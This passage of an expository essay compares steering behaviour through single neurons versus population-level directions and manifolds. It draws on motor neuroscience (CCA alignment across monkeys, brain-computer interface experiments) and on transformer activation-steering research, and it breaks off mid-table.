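# Steering Agents Through Single Units or Through Population Manifolds

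## Neurons, directions, subspaces and manifolds

Steering an agent here means changing what it does by altering its internal activity while it runs, without changing its input or training. Neuroscientists steer animals with electrical current or with optogenetics, in which light switches genetically modified cells on or off. Engineers steer a language model by overwriting some of the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing the next word. Both can target a single neuron, a fixed combination of many neurons, a set of such combinations, or the position of the whole population's activity on the surface where it normally stays.

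Motor neuroscience has renewed interest in the choice between single units and populations. Animals doing the same task share patterns of population activity, even though experimenters record different neurons in each animal. This finding favors describing movement at the population level, but it does not settle which level is best for intervening. People who oversee AI agents need to know that, because they want interventions that have the expected effect each time.

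### Activity as a point in space

If each neuron in a recording of 100 neurons has its own axis, the state of the population at one moment is a point in a 100-dimensional space, called the activity space. During a reaching movement, the point traces a path. A direction in this space is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 of neuron 1 plus 0.8 of neuron 2. A single neuron is the special case where only one weight is nonzero. Several directions span a subspace, a flat region that contains every point you can get by adding multiples of them.

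Neurons in a circuit excite and inhibit one another, so their firing rates vary together and most conceivable combinations of rates never occur. The manifold is the region that the population's activity occupies. *A neural manifold view of the brain* (Perich and Narain, 2025) defines it as the collective states available to a population under its internal constraints (connectivity) or external ones (the behavior).

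Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, measured such regions in the motor cortex of three macaques that performed wrist and grasping tasks. They recorded 45 to 91 units at a time, and 12 directions accounted for about 73% of the variance. An individual unit's activity in one task barely correlated with its activity in another (0.15 on average for the wrist tasks, 0.11 for grasping). Yet the 12 directions from one task captured 83% as much of another task's variance as that task's own 12 did, so the population occupied largely the same region across tasks. "The manifold" here is an approximation, because the experimenters chose to keep 12 directions, which left out about a quarter of the variance.

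A manifold can also curve. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds* gives the example of a bowl in a space of three neurons. The bowl extends along all three axes, but two numbers are enough to specify a position on its surface. Curvature arises easily, for example when each neuron fires only near its own preferred value of some variable, such as head direction. As the variable changes, different neurons become active in turn, and the path of activity bends toward a new axis each time. One number specifies a position along this path, but no low-dimensional subspace contains the whole path.

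Latent dynamics are the way the population's dominant shared patterns change over time. The simplest model, which Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, set out, has two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + d

Here y is the recorded firing of all the neurons, and x, the latent state, is a much shorter list of numbers. The matrix A carries the latent state forward by one time step, u is input from elsewhere, C converts the latent state into the firing of individual neurons, and d is their baseline firing. An experimenter can displace x, or can change A by cooling the tissue or infusing a drug. A displacement of x is on-manifold if activity stays inside the region it normally occupies, and off-manifold otherwise. Shenoy and Kao point out that stimulation chosen without regard to the manifold generally pushes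 activity off it.

*Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* describes a disagreement among neuroscientists over whether a manifold is a convenient summary of correlated data or reveals more fundamental dynamics beneath the firing of single cells. Intervention experiments can provide evidence on this question that recordings cannot.

### The same picture in a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each, called the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this list as a running sum, in which each layer reads the list, computes something, and adds its result. In Gemma 2-2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers.

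Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP works on one token at a time. It expands the token's list of numbers into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and compresses the result before adding it to the residual stream. A neuron is one entry of the longer list, just after the nonlinear function is applied. An entry of the residual stream is not a neuron in this sense.

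Directions, subspaces and manifolds apply unchanged to either list. A steering vector, for example, is a fixed direction that engineers add to a model's activations while it runs. Latent dynamics apply more loosely, because a transformer's state changes both from layer to layer and from token to token, and there is no single time axis for both kinds of change.

### Nested levels, and a worked example

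A neuron is a direction, a direction spans a one-dimensional subspace, and a subspace is a flat manifold. Editing one neuron is therefore an edit along a direction, so no experiment could show that editing neurons steers an agent while editing along directions does not. The dispute is about which restriction on an edit is useful. Restricting edits to single neurons leaves few candidates to search and makes each edit easy to describe. Allowing any direction means estimating thousands of weights from data, and the estimates may be poor. A manifold restricts where the state ends up, so the permitted step depends on where the state starts. On a curved manifold, the same edit may move activity along the surface from one point and off the surface from another.

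A two-neuron example shows the problem with a bad restriction. Suppose the rest of the system computes the strength of a behavior as 0.6 times neuron 1 plus 0.8 times neuron 2, so the weights are w = (0.6, 0.8). A second behavior depends on the same neurons with weights (0.8, −0.6). The goal is to raise the strength of the first behavior by 1.

| Edit | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | First readout | Second readout |
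|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add w | +0.60 | +0.80 | +1 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 alone | +1.67 | 0 | +1 | +1.33 |
| Neuron 2 alone | 0 | +1.25 | +1 | −0.75 |
| Both neurons equally | +0.71 | +0.71 | +1 | +0.14 |

Adding w produces the intended change with the shortest push and does not affect the second behavior. Changing only neuron 1 takes a push of 1.67 (1 divided by 0.6) and shifts the second behavior by 1.33, more than the intended change. The last row is the on-manifold edit for a circuit in which the two neurons always rise and fall together. It has a small side effect, but it is the only one of the four edits that leaves such a circuit in a state it could have reached by itself.

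The gap widens with the number of neurons. If a readout of unit length weights 10,000 neurons equally, each weight is 0.01, so a single neuron has to move by 100 to match the effect of a push of length 1 spread equally across all of them. But the better intervention also depends on which other behaviors depend on the population. If the second behavior depends only on neuron 1, adding w shifts it by 0.6, while moving only neuron 2 by 1.25 has the same effect on the first behavior and leaves the second unchanged.

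In experiments with brain-computer interfaces, which move a cursor according to recorded neural activity, the experimenter knows exactly how activity is converted into movement. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, a matrix converts ten numbers that summarize population activity into the two components of the cursor's velocity. The remaining eight dimensions are the matrix's null space, and even a large intervention has no effect on the cursor if it changes activity only in those dimensions.

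### Why one neuron serves several concepts

Real networks seem to need far more concepts than they have neurons. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) recall in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in the human brain also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents concepts using more directions than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them.

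Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate superposition with color. Two neurons can hold three color features if red points along (1, 0), green along (−1/2, √3/2) and blue along (−1/2, −√3/2), like the corners of an equilateral triangle. Neuron 1 then helps represent all three colors. A dark red, one third of full red, lands on the same point as a salmon that mixes full red with two thirds of green and of blue. This ambiguity vanishes if at most two of the three features are ever active together. Superposition depends on this condition, called sparsity. They prove that, for some well-spread sets of directions, a simple readout can recover every pattern with at most on the order of √d active features, where d is the number of neurons.

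Networks learn such arrangements through training alone. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

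Superposition causes interference when steering with single neurons, and choosing the right direction reduces this interference but doesn't eliminate it. In the color example, raising neuron 2 increases green and decreases blue. Adding the green direction also lowers the red and blue readouts by half a unit each. A nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero hides this overlap when red and blue are both absent, but not when one of them is present.

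### Why neurons still matter

Concepts may lie along directions that cut across neurons, and in the residual stream the neuron axes are nearly arbitrary. Rotating the stream, and reversing the rotation wherever a layer reads from it, gives a model that computes the same function in different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a trained model and found only tiny changes in its performance. But they also found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that reached extreme values, which would not be expected if the axes were arbitrary. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights in training, which treats each coordinate separately.

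No such rotation is possible inside the MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The axes there form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes features more likely to align with them but doesn't guarantee it. Arora and colleagues show that this matters in practice. They searched for the smallest set of units that could sustain subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and the sets were about 100 times smaller with MLP neurons than with coordinates of the MLP's compressed output.

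Evidence from brains and artificial networks also indicates that the tuning of single neurons is not arbitrary. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that the axes of individual units agree between individuals, between artificial networks of different designs, and between brains and artificial networks. This conflicts with the view of Gallego and colleagues that single neurons are randomly oriented glimpses of the population, which implies that one set of axes should be as good as another. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that image classifiers trained from different random starts match better neuron by neuron than after a rotation of their axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers an explanation. It proves that when two networks are close to the minimum size for a hard enough task, similarity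 up to a linear map in adjacent layers forces their single-unit axes to agree. Similarity of tuning cannot establish whether changing one neuron's activity controls anything.

### Decoding and control

Decoding means reading a behavior or concept from activity, while control means changing the behavior by changing the activity. A decoder, which machine-learning researchers usually call a probe, is often just a direction. Researchers project the state onto it and compare the score with a threshold. *Decoding the Brain* examines the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, the pattern probably represents that information. Using the decoder for control adds the assumption that changing the activity it reads will change the behavior.

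A neuron can have a large decoding weight even if it has no effect on behavior. Suppose neuron 1 carries a signal plus noise, and neuron 2 carries the same noise but no signal. The best decoder subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1, so it gives both neurons weights of equal size, although stimulating neuron 2 may not affect behavior. Optogenetics and similar tools matter because they can test such effects directly. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, credit them with shifting neuroscience toward causal tests.

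Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the gap between the best directions for probing and for steering in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They started from the mean difference, which is the average state on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. They then corrected it step by step for the spread within each group, which should improve decoding. The best probes distinguished true answers from false ones, and positive reviews from negative ones, almost perfectly. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best probe's direction was. Steering with the best probe's direction changed behavior 21 to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference for truthfulness, and about as much for sentiment.

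The gap between detecting a property and controlling it can be wider. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B about real and invented places, people and events. From layer 5 on, a probe separated the two without error. A single neuron reached 88% accuracy, yet disabling the 500 most discriminating neurons in its layer did not change the model's behavior. Steering along the difference between the group means made fabrication more common. A direction built from the model's output vocabulary, which promotes words that open a refusal, had more effect on behavior but was a weak detector. It lay about 83 degrees from a detection direction built in the same way. For a simpler behavior, whether the model wraps data in formatting marks, one direction worked for both detection and control. Galeone and colleagues warn against using the angle to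 predict whether one direction will do both, because it failed as a predictor when they tested it. A decoder can therefore suggest what to steer, but only an intervention can confirm that steering it works.

### Five tests of reliable control

Five tests distinguish a reliable target for steering from one that worked by chance: how large the effect is, how consistent it is across inputs, what side effects it has, whether it changes gradually with the strength of the intervention, and whether it carries over to other individuals or models.

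Size of effect is how far steering moves the behavior on average. A common measure in language models is the change steering causes in the gap between the model's score for an answer that shows the behavior and its score for one that does not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, uses this measure along with a measure of consistency, the share of inputs on which steering moves the gap the wrong way. The second measure is needed because an average doesn't show how much the effect varies across inputs. A mean gain of 1 may come from a gain of 1 on every input, or from a gain of 3 on 60% of them and a loss of 2 on the rest.

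A side effect is a change in behavior that the intervention was not meant to cause. Sadeghi and Becker measure how much steering disturbs the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences. They compare directions only at equal disturbance, because otherwise a direction could score better simply by being applied more strongly. They acknowledge that neutral sentences are a narrow sample. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures side effects more broadly, scoring each of about 128,000 generated texts per model on 67 behaviors. Two separate sets of prompts gave similar patterns of side effects, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

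Graded response means that a slightly stronger push produces slightly more of the behavior, so an operator can control how much of it to produce. The formatting direction of Galeone and colleagues has a perfect record, but its response is not graded. Below a strength of 2.5 every output had the marks, and above 3.5 none did. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) objects that the slope of the response over a limited range cannot distinguish a handle with a weaker maximum effect from one that needs a stronger push.

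Portability is whether a handle found in one animal or model works in another. It usually requires a translation, because two brains have no ready-made neuron-by-neuron correspondence, and two models may not even have the same number of coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker fit a linear map between two models on neutral text, use it to carry a steering direction across, and divide the effect of that direction by the effect of one found in the target model. A ratio of 1 means the translated direction has as large an effect as the target model's own. If the ratio is low, researchers have to find the handle again in each new model.

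## How shared dynamics are found across animals

Two monkeys can make nearly the same reach although their brains differ in wiring and in the details of their cells. Each brain may produce the movement with its own pattern of population activity, or both may use the same pattern, expressed through different neurons. Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested the second possibility in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*. They reasoned that members of a species develop similarly organized circuits and that these circuits limit the activity a population can produce, so latent dynamics should be similar whenever animals behave similarly.

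### From spikes to ten signals

The main recordings come from three macaques that moved a handle from the center of a workspace to one of eight targets around it. Electrode arrays in motor and premotor cortex recorded 54 to 345 units per session. Each unit is one neuron or a few neurons that the recording does not separate. Safaie and colleagues used 15 successful trials for each target and kept the data from 50 milliseconds before movement onset to 400 milliseconds after.

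They counted each unit's spikes in 30-millisecond bins, took the square root of the counts, and smoothed the result with a bell-shaped curve (standard deviation 50 milliseconds). They dropped units that fired less than once a second. Then they joined the trials end to end without averaging them. With 15 bins per trial and 120 trials, a session becomes a table with one row per unit and 1,800 columns.

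Principal component analysis (PCA) shrinks this table. It finds the direction in activity space along which the population varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Safaie and colleagues kept the first ten directions, which held about 60% of the variance, and left the rest out of the comparison. Each session is now a matrix L of ten signals, called its latent dynamics, over 1,800 time points.

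PCA treats each session separately, so the first signal in one monkey need not match the first signal in another and may instead correspond to a mixture of several. Comparing the animals requires undoing this mixing.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of one animal's ten signals and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has ten pairs. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, give the algebra for two recordings A and B. The first step is a QR decomposition of each latent matrix, turned on its side so that time runs down the rows:

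L_Aᵀ = Q_A R_A

L_Bᵀ = Q_B R_B

If every signal has a mean of zero, the ten columns of Q_A are uncorrelated time courses of equal size, and mixtures of them can reproduce all ten original signals. R_A is the 10 × 10 matrix that does the reproducing. The second step multiplies the two Q matrices and applies a singular value decomposition:

Q_Aᵀ Q_B = U S Vᵀ

The product on the left contains the correlation of every column of Q_A with every column of Q_B. The decomposition splits it into two rotations (possibly with reflections), U and V, and a diagonal matrix S. The entries on the diagonal of S are the canonical correlations, sorted from largest to smallest, and each lies between 0 and 1. The last step turns the rotations into weights for the original signals:

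M_A = R_A⁻¹ U

M_B = R_B⁻¹ V

Multiplying L_Aᵀ by M_A and L_Bᵀ by M_B gives the matched signals. To use B's activity in a decoder built for A, researchers compute L_Bᵀ M_B M_A⁻¹, which expresses B's signals in A's coordinates.

In a simpler example with two signals per animal instead of ten, one animal has a and b, which are uncorrelated and equally strong, and the other has a + b and a − b. The correlations between the two animals' signals are only 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71, but the matrix of these correlations has singular values of 1 and 1, so CCA finds a perfect match. If the second animal had a and an unrelated signal c, the canonical correlations would be 1 and 0.

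CCA therefore gives the same result after any reversible linear remixing of an animal's signals, including one that stretches a faint signal to the size of a strong one. Dynamics are "preserved" in this sense if they agree up to a linear map. To address the stretching, Safaie and colleagues checked that the matched signals account for a large share of the neural variance. They also repeated the analysis with the Procrustes method, which allows rotation, reflection and uniform scaling but no uneven stretching, and found largely similar results.

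CCA also requires each column of one matrix to describe the same moment of the same kind of movement as the corresponding column of the other. *Comparing high-dimensional neural recordings by aligning their low-dimensional latent representations* (2022) identifies this requirement as the main problem with CCA, because it is hard to meet unless the recordings are simultaneous. Safaie and colleagues met it approximately by pairing each reach with a reach to the same target in the other animal. Other methods avoid the need for pairing by matching the overall distributions of latent states. However, *Deep probabilistic model synthesis enables unified modeling of whole-brain neural activity* (2026) warns that these methods can map dissimilar states onto each other when the subjects behave differently.

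Even when activity has the same shape in every animal, comparing animals still requires an outside reference. In *Recurrent latent dynamics in spinal circuits enable a digital twin*, activity traced a ring in all seven animals after spinal cord stimulation, but the rings differed in orientation, radius and pace, so comparing them required a marker such as the onset of stimulation or the change in blood pressure.

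### Results in monkeys and mice

Safaie and colleagues averaged the top four canonical correlations for each pair of sessions. They set an upper benchmark by matching two random subsets of trials from a single session, and a lower one by shuffling the targets and taking time windows from anywhere in the recording. Correlations between monkeys came close to the upper benchmark and far exceeded the lower one, whether they kept 2 dimensions or 19.

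| Recording | Animals | Sessions | Comparisons between animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey motor cortex, reaching to eight targets | 3 | 21 | 126 |
| Monkey motor cortex, planning those reaches | 2 | 18 | 72 |
| Monkey motor cortex, reaching to random targets | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Mouse motor cortex, reaching for a joystick | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Mouse striatum, reaching for a joystick | 4 | 6 | 13 |

The sample is smaller than the number of comparisons suggests. The three monkeys contributed 12, 6 and 3 sessions, and pairing every session with every session from a different monkey gives 126 comparisons. These come from only three pairs of animals, but the statistical tests on decoding treat each comparison as a separate data point.

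Safaie and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to predict one monkey's hand position from its latent dynamics, then used the network to predict another monkey's hand position from matched signals. Its accuracy approached that of networks trained and tested on the same monkey, though the gap was statistically significant. Without matching, it did much worse. Using separate trials for matching, training and testing made a negligible difference.

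The mice reached for a joystick that appeared on the left or the right and pulled it. Latent dynamics matched less closely between mice than between monkeys, and decoders transferred less well. The mice's movements also varied more from trial to trial, and across both species, pairs of sessions with more similar behavior had more similar dynamics. In the same mice, Safaie and colleagues recorded from the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that sends no direct output to the spinal cord. Dynamics there were as strongly correlated between mice as in motor cortex, and decoding between mice was as accurate.

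The planning results matter because they cannot be explained by similar arm movements sending similar sensory signals back to motor cortex. Two of the monkeys had to wait for a cue after seeing the target. During the wait, their dynamics matched about as well as during the reach, and a simple classifier trained on one monkey predicted the other's upcoming target nearly as well as one trained on that other monkey.

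Reaching to eight fixed targets is an undemanding task, so Safaie and colleagues also analyzed sequences of reaches to random places. They grouped the reaches by starting point and direction and found up to 29 groups that two monkeys shared. The dynamics still matched, even with about 20 neurons per animal. All ten comparisons used the same reference session from one monkey, so this is a narrower test than the first. Still, the finding that so few neurons were enough is consistent with Gallego and colleagues' 2018 comparison of wrist and grasping tasks. Most units in that study contributed to all 12 main directions of population activity, and a random 60% of the units gave much the same directions as the full set.

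### Controls

CCA always returns the best match it can find, so controls are needed to show that it doesn't find a good match in any pair of datasets. The task layout alone might produce a good match, because eight targets in a circle produce eight clusters of activity, and two sets of eight clusters may be easy to superimpose. To test this, Safaie and colleagues averaged each unit's activity over each trial, matched the resulting clusters, and applied the same weights to the full time courses. The clusters matched well, but the time courses correlated much less than when CCA had matched them directly. In the random-target task, shuffling the kinds of reach so that CCA paired different movements across animals also lowered the correlations.

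Another control compared one monkey doing two related tasks with two monkeys doing the same task. The dynamics differed more between the single monkey's two tasks than between the two monkeys, even though the single monkey's recordings came from the same brain and electrodes. This is compatible with the 2018 finding by Gallego and colleagues that one monkey's activity occupies much the same region across tasks, because the path through that region can still depend on the task.

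Safaie and colleagues then asked whether identical behavior forces identical dynamics. They trained recurrent networks of 300 units to reproduce the monkeys' reaches, and added a penalty to the training objective of some of them:

L_constrained = L + α (c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + c₄²)

L is the error in the reach, and c₁ to c₄ are the top four canonical correlations between the new network and one trained earlier without the penalty. A larger α pushes the new network toward different dynamics. As α rose from 0 to 0.5, the dynamics diverged while the reaches stayed accurate. The connection weights of the divergent networks also changed more during training, and in more dimensions. Safaie and colleagues concluded that similar behavior is necessary but not sufficient for similar dynamics, and that the similarity between animals probably reflects constraints their circuits share.

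The experiment shows that other solutions exist, but it is weaker evidence about where the constraints come from. The networks without the penalty started from different random weights and shared no genes, yet their dynamics were more alike than those of the penalized networks. A common architecture, task and training method may be enough to make dynamics similar. But learning to produce a movement does not always lead a network to produce it the way the brain does. In an earlier simulation that Gallego and colleagues mention, networks reproduced recorded muscle activity accurately, but resembled the monkeys' cortex only when the modelers had regularized them (restricted them toward simpler solutions).

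### Stability over years and in free movement

CCA was first used in this line of work to compare an animal with itself. Gallego and colleagues recorded from six monkeys on 137 days, over spans of up to two years, while the neurons that each electrode picked up gradually changed. In one monkey's motor cortex, matching the signals with CCA raised the similarity between days from 0.38 to 0.93 of the similarity within a day. In an example from premotor cortex, a classifier identified which of eight targets was coming up in 73% of trials on the day of training. On another day, it was correct in 54% of trials with matched signals and 23% with the recorded activity. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* applies the same combination of PCA and CCA to recordings from two people who imagined reaching, over 1,106 and 871 days.

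There is good reason to expect a linear map to work within one animal, because both days' recordings sample the same population. Going from a million or more neurons to a hundred recorded ones, and from those to ten signals, are both linear operations. Two animals share no population, so a linear match between them is a discovery about brains rather than a consequence of how electrodes work. The two studies are not independent, because Safaie and colleagues reused part of the earlier recordings.

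Gallego and colleagues tested whether CCA is so flexible that it could make changing dynamics look stable. They multiplied each trial's latent signals by a cosine wave that completed one cycle per trial, which left the units' average rates and directional preferences largely intact. Matching and decoding both got worse, so CCA cannot undo a nonlinear change of this kind. It would completely undo a linear change, and they say they don't know how likely such changes are in a real brain.

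All these animals made trained, repetitive movements. In *Conserved structures of neural activity in sensorimotor cortex of freely moving rats*, Melbaum, Russo and colleagues (2022) let six rats roam a box in search of water and labeled their behavior as stepping, turning, drinking, grooming, rearing or resting. Free movement provides no trials to pair, so they used the Procrustes method to match the average activity for each behavior across recordings. They fitted the match on four behaviors and tested whether a classifier trained on one recording could distinguish the other two behaviors in another.

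This is a harder test than matching and decoding the same kind of movement, because the behaviors the classifier had to distinguish did not influence the match. Accuracy was modest, exceeding 60% (chance was 50%) in 275 of 1,980 combinations of recordings, some of which came from the same rat. In the tenth of recordings with the clearest signals, it averaged 59.7%. Melbaum and colleagues had also kept only the recordings whose population activity had a clear saddle-like shape, about 55% of the total. Accuracy rose with the number of units and the quality of the signal, so poor sampling may partly explain the modest results.

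They also found that PCA worked significantly worse than two methods that can follow a curved manifold, whereas a flat manifold was enough for Safaie and colleagues. A plausible reason for the difference is that one kind of reach covers a small, nearly flat piece of the manifold, while six unrelated behaviors cover enough of it for the curvature to matter.

### Cognitive tasks

Safaie and colleagues expected individuals to differ more in the brain areas that support memory and decision-making, which are less closely tied to movement than planning a reach is. In *Preservation of neural dynamics across individuals during cognitive tasks*, Lazar, Safaie and Gallego (2025) studied the prefrontal cortex of macaques that saw a cue, remembered it through a blank period, and then chose the target associated with it. The dynamics matched less well across individuals than in the motor studies, and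 the match was worst during the blank period.

The match depended strongly on how well the activity revealed the upcoming target, which varied between animals. Lazar and colleagues suggest that some monkeys kept the cue in mind while others already held the target in mind. This is plausible because animals can perform similarly while using different strategies. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* cites evidence that rats did so in a decision task. But the explanation needs independent evidence of each monkey's strategy, because if strategies are inferred from the match itself, no result could contradict the hypothesis that similar computations have similar dynamics.

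Each monkey had also developed its own fidgets, which reflected what it was thinking about. When Lazar and colleagues removed the parts of the dynamics related to movement, the match between monkeys got worse, so some of the similarity that had seemed cognitive was related to movement.

Results in mice are more favorable, although they also involve visible behavior. *Neuronal tuning to threat exposure remains stable in the mouse prefrontal cortex* reports that models trained on one mouse classified another mouse as struggling or immobile about as accurately as they classified the first. *Population-level coding of avoidance learning in medial prefrontal cortex* combines trials from different mice in one subspace, which works only if the mice's task-related activity follows similar dynamics.

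### Low-dimensional brains or simple tasks

Ten signals can represent the activity of hundreds of neurons only if that activity is close to low-dimensional, and researchers disagree about why it looks that way. Some attribute it to the experiments. *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex* found that planning activity mainly encoded three quantities, the two coordinates of the reach's endpoint and its maximum speed. These are enough to specify a quick reach, and the paper acknowledges that the low dimensionality might come from the task.

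*Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex* describes a general form of this argument, called neural task complexity, in which the task limits the measurable dimensionality however many neurons researchers record. Suppose activity changes appreciably only every 100 milliseconds. A 450-millisecond reach then has four or five distinct moments, so reaches to eight targets produce at most about 40 distinct states. These states can span no more than about 40 dimensions, and they span far fewer if neighboring targets evoke similar activity. Artificial networks show the same effect. In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, networks trained on a standard set of cognitive tasks had two- or three-dimensional activity, apparently because the only important variable was the angle of the response.

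The other side points to patterns of neural activity that persist when the task changes. Gallego and colleagues argued in 2018 that patterns imposed by a task would be unlikely to persist across several tasks. The neural patterns persisted much more than patterns of muscle activity did, so similar muscle use does not explain their persistence. But all the tasks involved skilled use of the wrist and hand, and the paper mentions a study of mice in which neural activity during reaching and treadmill walking occupied perpendicular regions.

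Counts of dimensions across many tasks partly support both sides. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* counted the directions needed to capture 90% of the variance in two monkeys. The count was two to four in every region for single tasks, but for all tasks together it was about eight in premotor cortex and only about five each in primary motor and somatosensory cortex. Dimensionality grew with the range of tasks, as the skeptics would expect, but the same tasks raised it by different amounts in different regions, so the task is not the only influence. For Safaie and colleagues, ten directions captured only 60% of the variance, so no such count can safely be read as a property of the brain.

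Part of the disagreement is about which dimensions to count. Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, built a model in which two latent variables circle endlessly and each neuron switches on when its own weighted sum of the two is positive. Two numbers describe the state completely, but the on-off responses spread the activity over infinitely many directions. By their formula, the first two directions account for 81% of the variance, the next two for 9%, and the rest for ever smaller shares. PCA would therefore find many dimensions in this two-dimensional system.

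Schmutz and colleagues then recorded about 19,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice and fitted a model that allows for such responses. A few latent variables explained activity during moving stripes and without any stimulus, but not the responses to natural photographs, so the number needed in visual cortex depends on the input. Safaie and colleagues attribute the low dimensionality of their recordings partly to smooth, constrained movements. Their random-target task provides the best available evidence that dynamics still match across animals in a richer task, but it still involves only reaching in a plane.

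### What else could produce a match

Two populations might match simply because both track the hand's movement. In a planar reach, the hand's position and velocity make up four signals over time. If each population encoded these signals linearly and the populations shared nothing else, their top four canonical correlations would still be about as high as the correlation between the two animals' movements. Safaie and colleagues use the average of the top four canonical correlations as their summary measure.

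A simulation in the long-term study by Gallego and colleagues is evidence against this explanation. They described each unit by a tuning curve, a formula that predicts its firing from the direction and speed of the hand, and generated artificial populations from the curves. These populations matched across days, but significantly less well than the real ones. However, the simulation compared days within an animal, and Safaie and colleagues cite it without repeating it between animals. The planning results are also evidence against the explanation because the hand is not yet moving during planning, although both monkeys are preparing to reach for the same target.

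Decoding across individuals does not settle whether their dynamics are shared, either. Rizzoglio, Altan and colleagues (2023), in *From monkeys to humans*, used CCA to apply one monkey's decoder of muscle activity to another monkey, and to a man with a paralyzed hand. It worked better the more similar the latent signals were. But a simpler decoder, trained to predict one monkey's muscle activity directly from another monkey's neurons without comparing the two brains, was consistently more accurate. In one example it explained 64% of the variance, compared with 77% for a decoder built within a single monkey. Predicting across individuals requires only that both brains carry information about the same movement at the same time.

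Matched paths also do not imply matched mechanisms. CCA pairs each trial with an arbitrary trial to the same target, so it can mostly match only the average path for that target. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) shows that, in a linear system, one cannot tell from the average path whether the population generates its own activity or follows input from elsewhere. Dynamical similarity analysis, which *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes, comes closer to comparing mechanisms. It fits a linear rule for how each population moves from one state to the next, then measures how much the two rules differ.

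The results also leave open whether individual neurons have counterparts in other animals. Safaie and colleagues never tried to pair neurons between animals, and their arrays sampled perhaps one task-related neuron in ten thousand, so they could have missed a neuron's close counterpart in another monkey. If all neurons had such counterparts, the populations would naturally share latent dynamics. But populations could also share dynamics without them. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) simulated networks whose latent dynamics stayed stable after almost every neuron had changed what it encoded. Shared dynamics are therefore compatible with both interchangeable neurons and neurons that have fixed roles. Khosla and colleagues found agreement in single-unit tuning between individuals, which somewhat favors fixed roles.

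All of this evidence is correlational, because none of these comparisons involved changing neural activity to see what the animal would do. A direction that two monkeys share could be a by-product of movement in both. Only experiments that push activity along that direction, with stimulation or through a brain-computer interface, can test this.

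## What happens when population activity is pushed off its usual course

Experimenters can push population activity off its usual course in two ways. They can reward an animal for producing unusual activity, which tests what its brain can generate, or they can impose activity with light or electrical current, which tests how that activity affects behavior. A manifold could limit the activity an animal can generate without determining which stimulation will move its arm.

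### Changing what the cursor responds to

The review *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* explains that in a brain-computer interface, only the recorded neurons move the cursor. An experimenter can choose how their activity maps to the cursor's velocity, and so decide which activity the task requires and see whether the monkey learns to produce it.

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, used this freedom to compare activity inside and outside the usual manifold. Two macaques moved a cursor from the center of a screen to one of eight targets, using 85 to 91 units in primary motor cortex. Every 45 milliseconds, the interface computed the cursor's velocity v from the units' spike counts y:

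v(t) = M v(t−1) + K S β y(t)

The matrix β estimates the strengths of ten patterns of shared activity, S puts them on a common scale, and K turns them into horizontal and vertical velocity. M carries over some of the previous velocity, which smooths the movement. The ten patterns came from factor analysis, a method related to PCA that separates the variation units share from each unit's own noise. Together they span a flat manifold, which Sadtler and colleagues re-estimated each day.

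Once a monkey was controlling the cursor well, the experimenters changed the map in one of two places. Shuffling the ten patterns just before K kept the map inside the manifold, because the cursor still responded to familiar patterns, though each now moved it differently. Shuffling the units before β took the map outside the manifold, because the cursor now responded to combinations of unit activity that did not normally occur.

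Suppose a population has four neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 always fire at the same rate, a, and neurons 3 and 4 always fire at the same rate, b.

| Map | Cursor velocity | Velocity during normal activity | How to move right |
|---|---|---|---|
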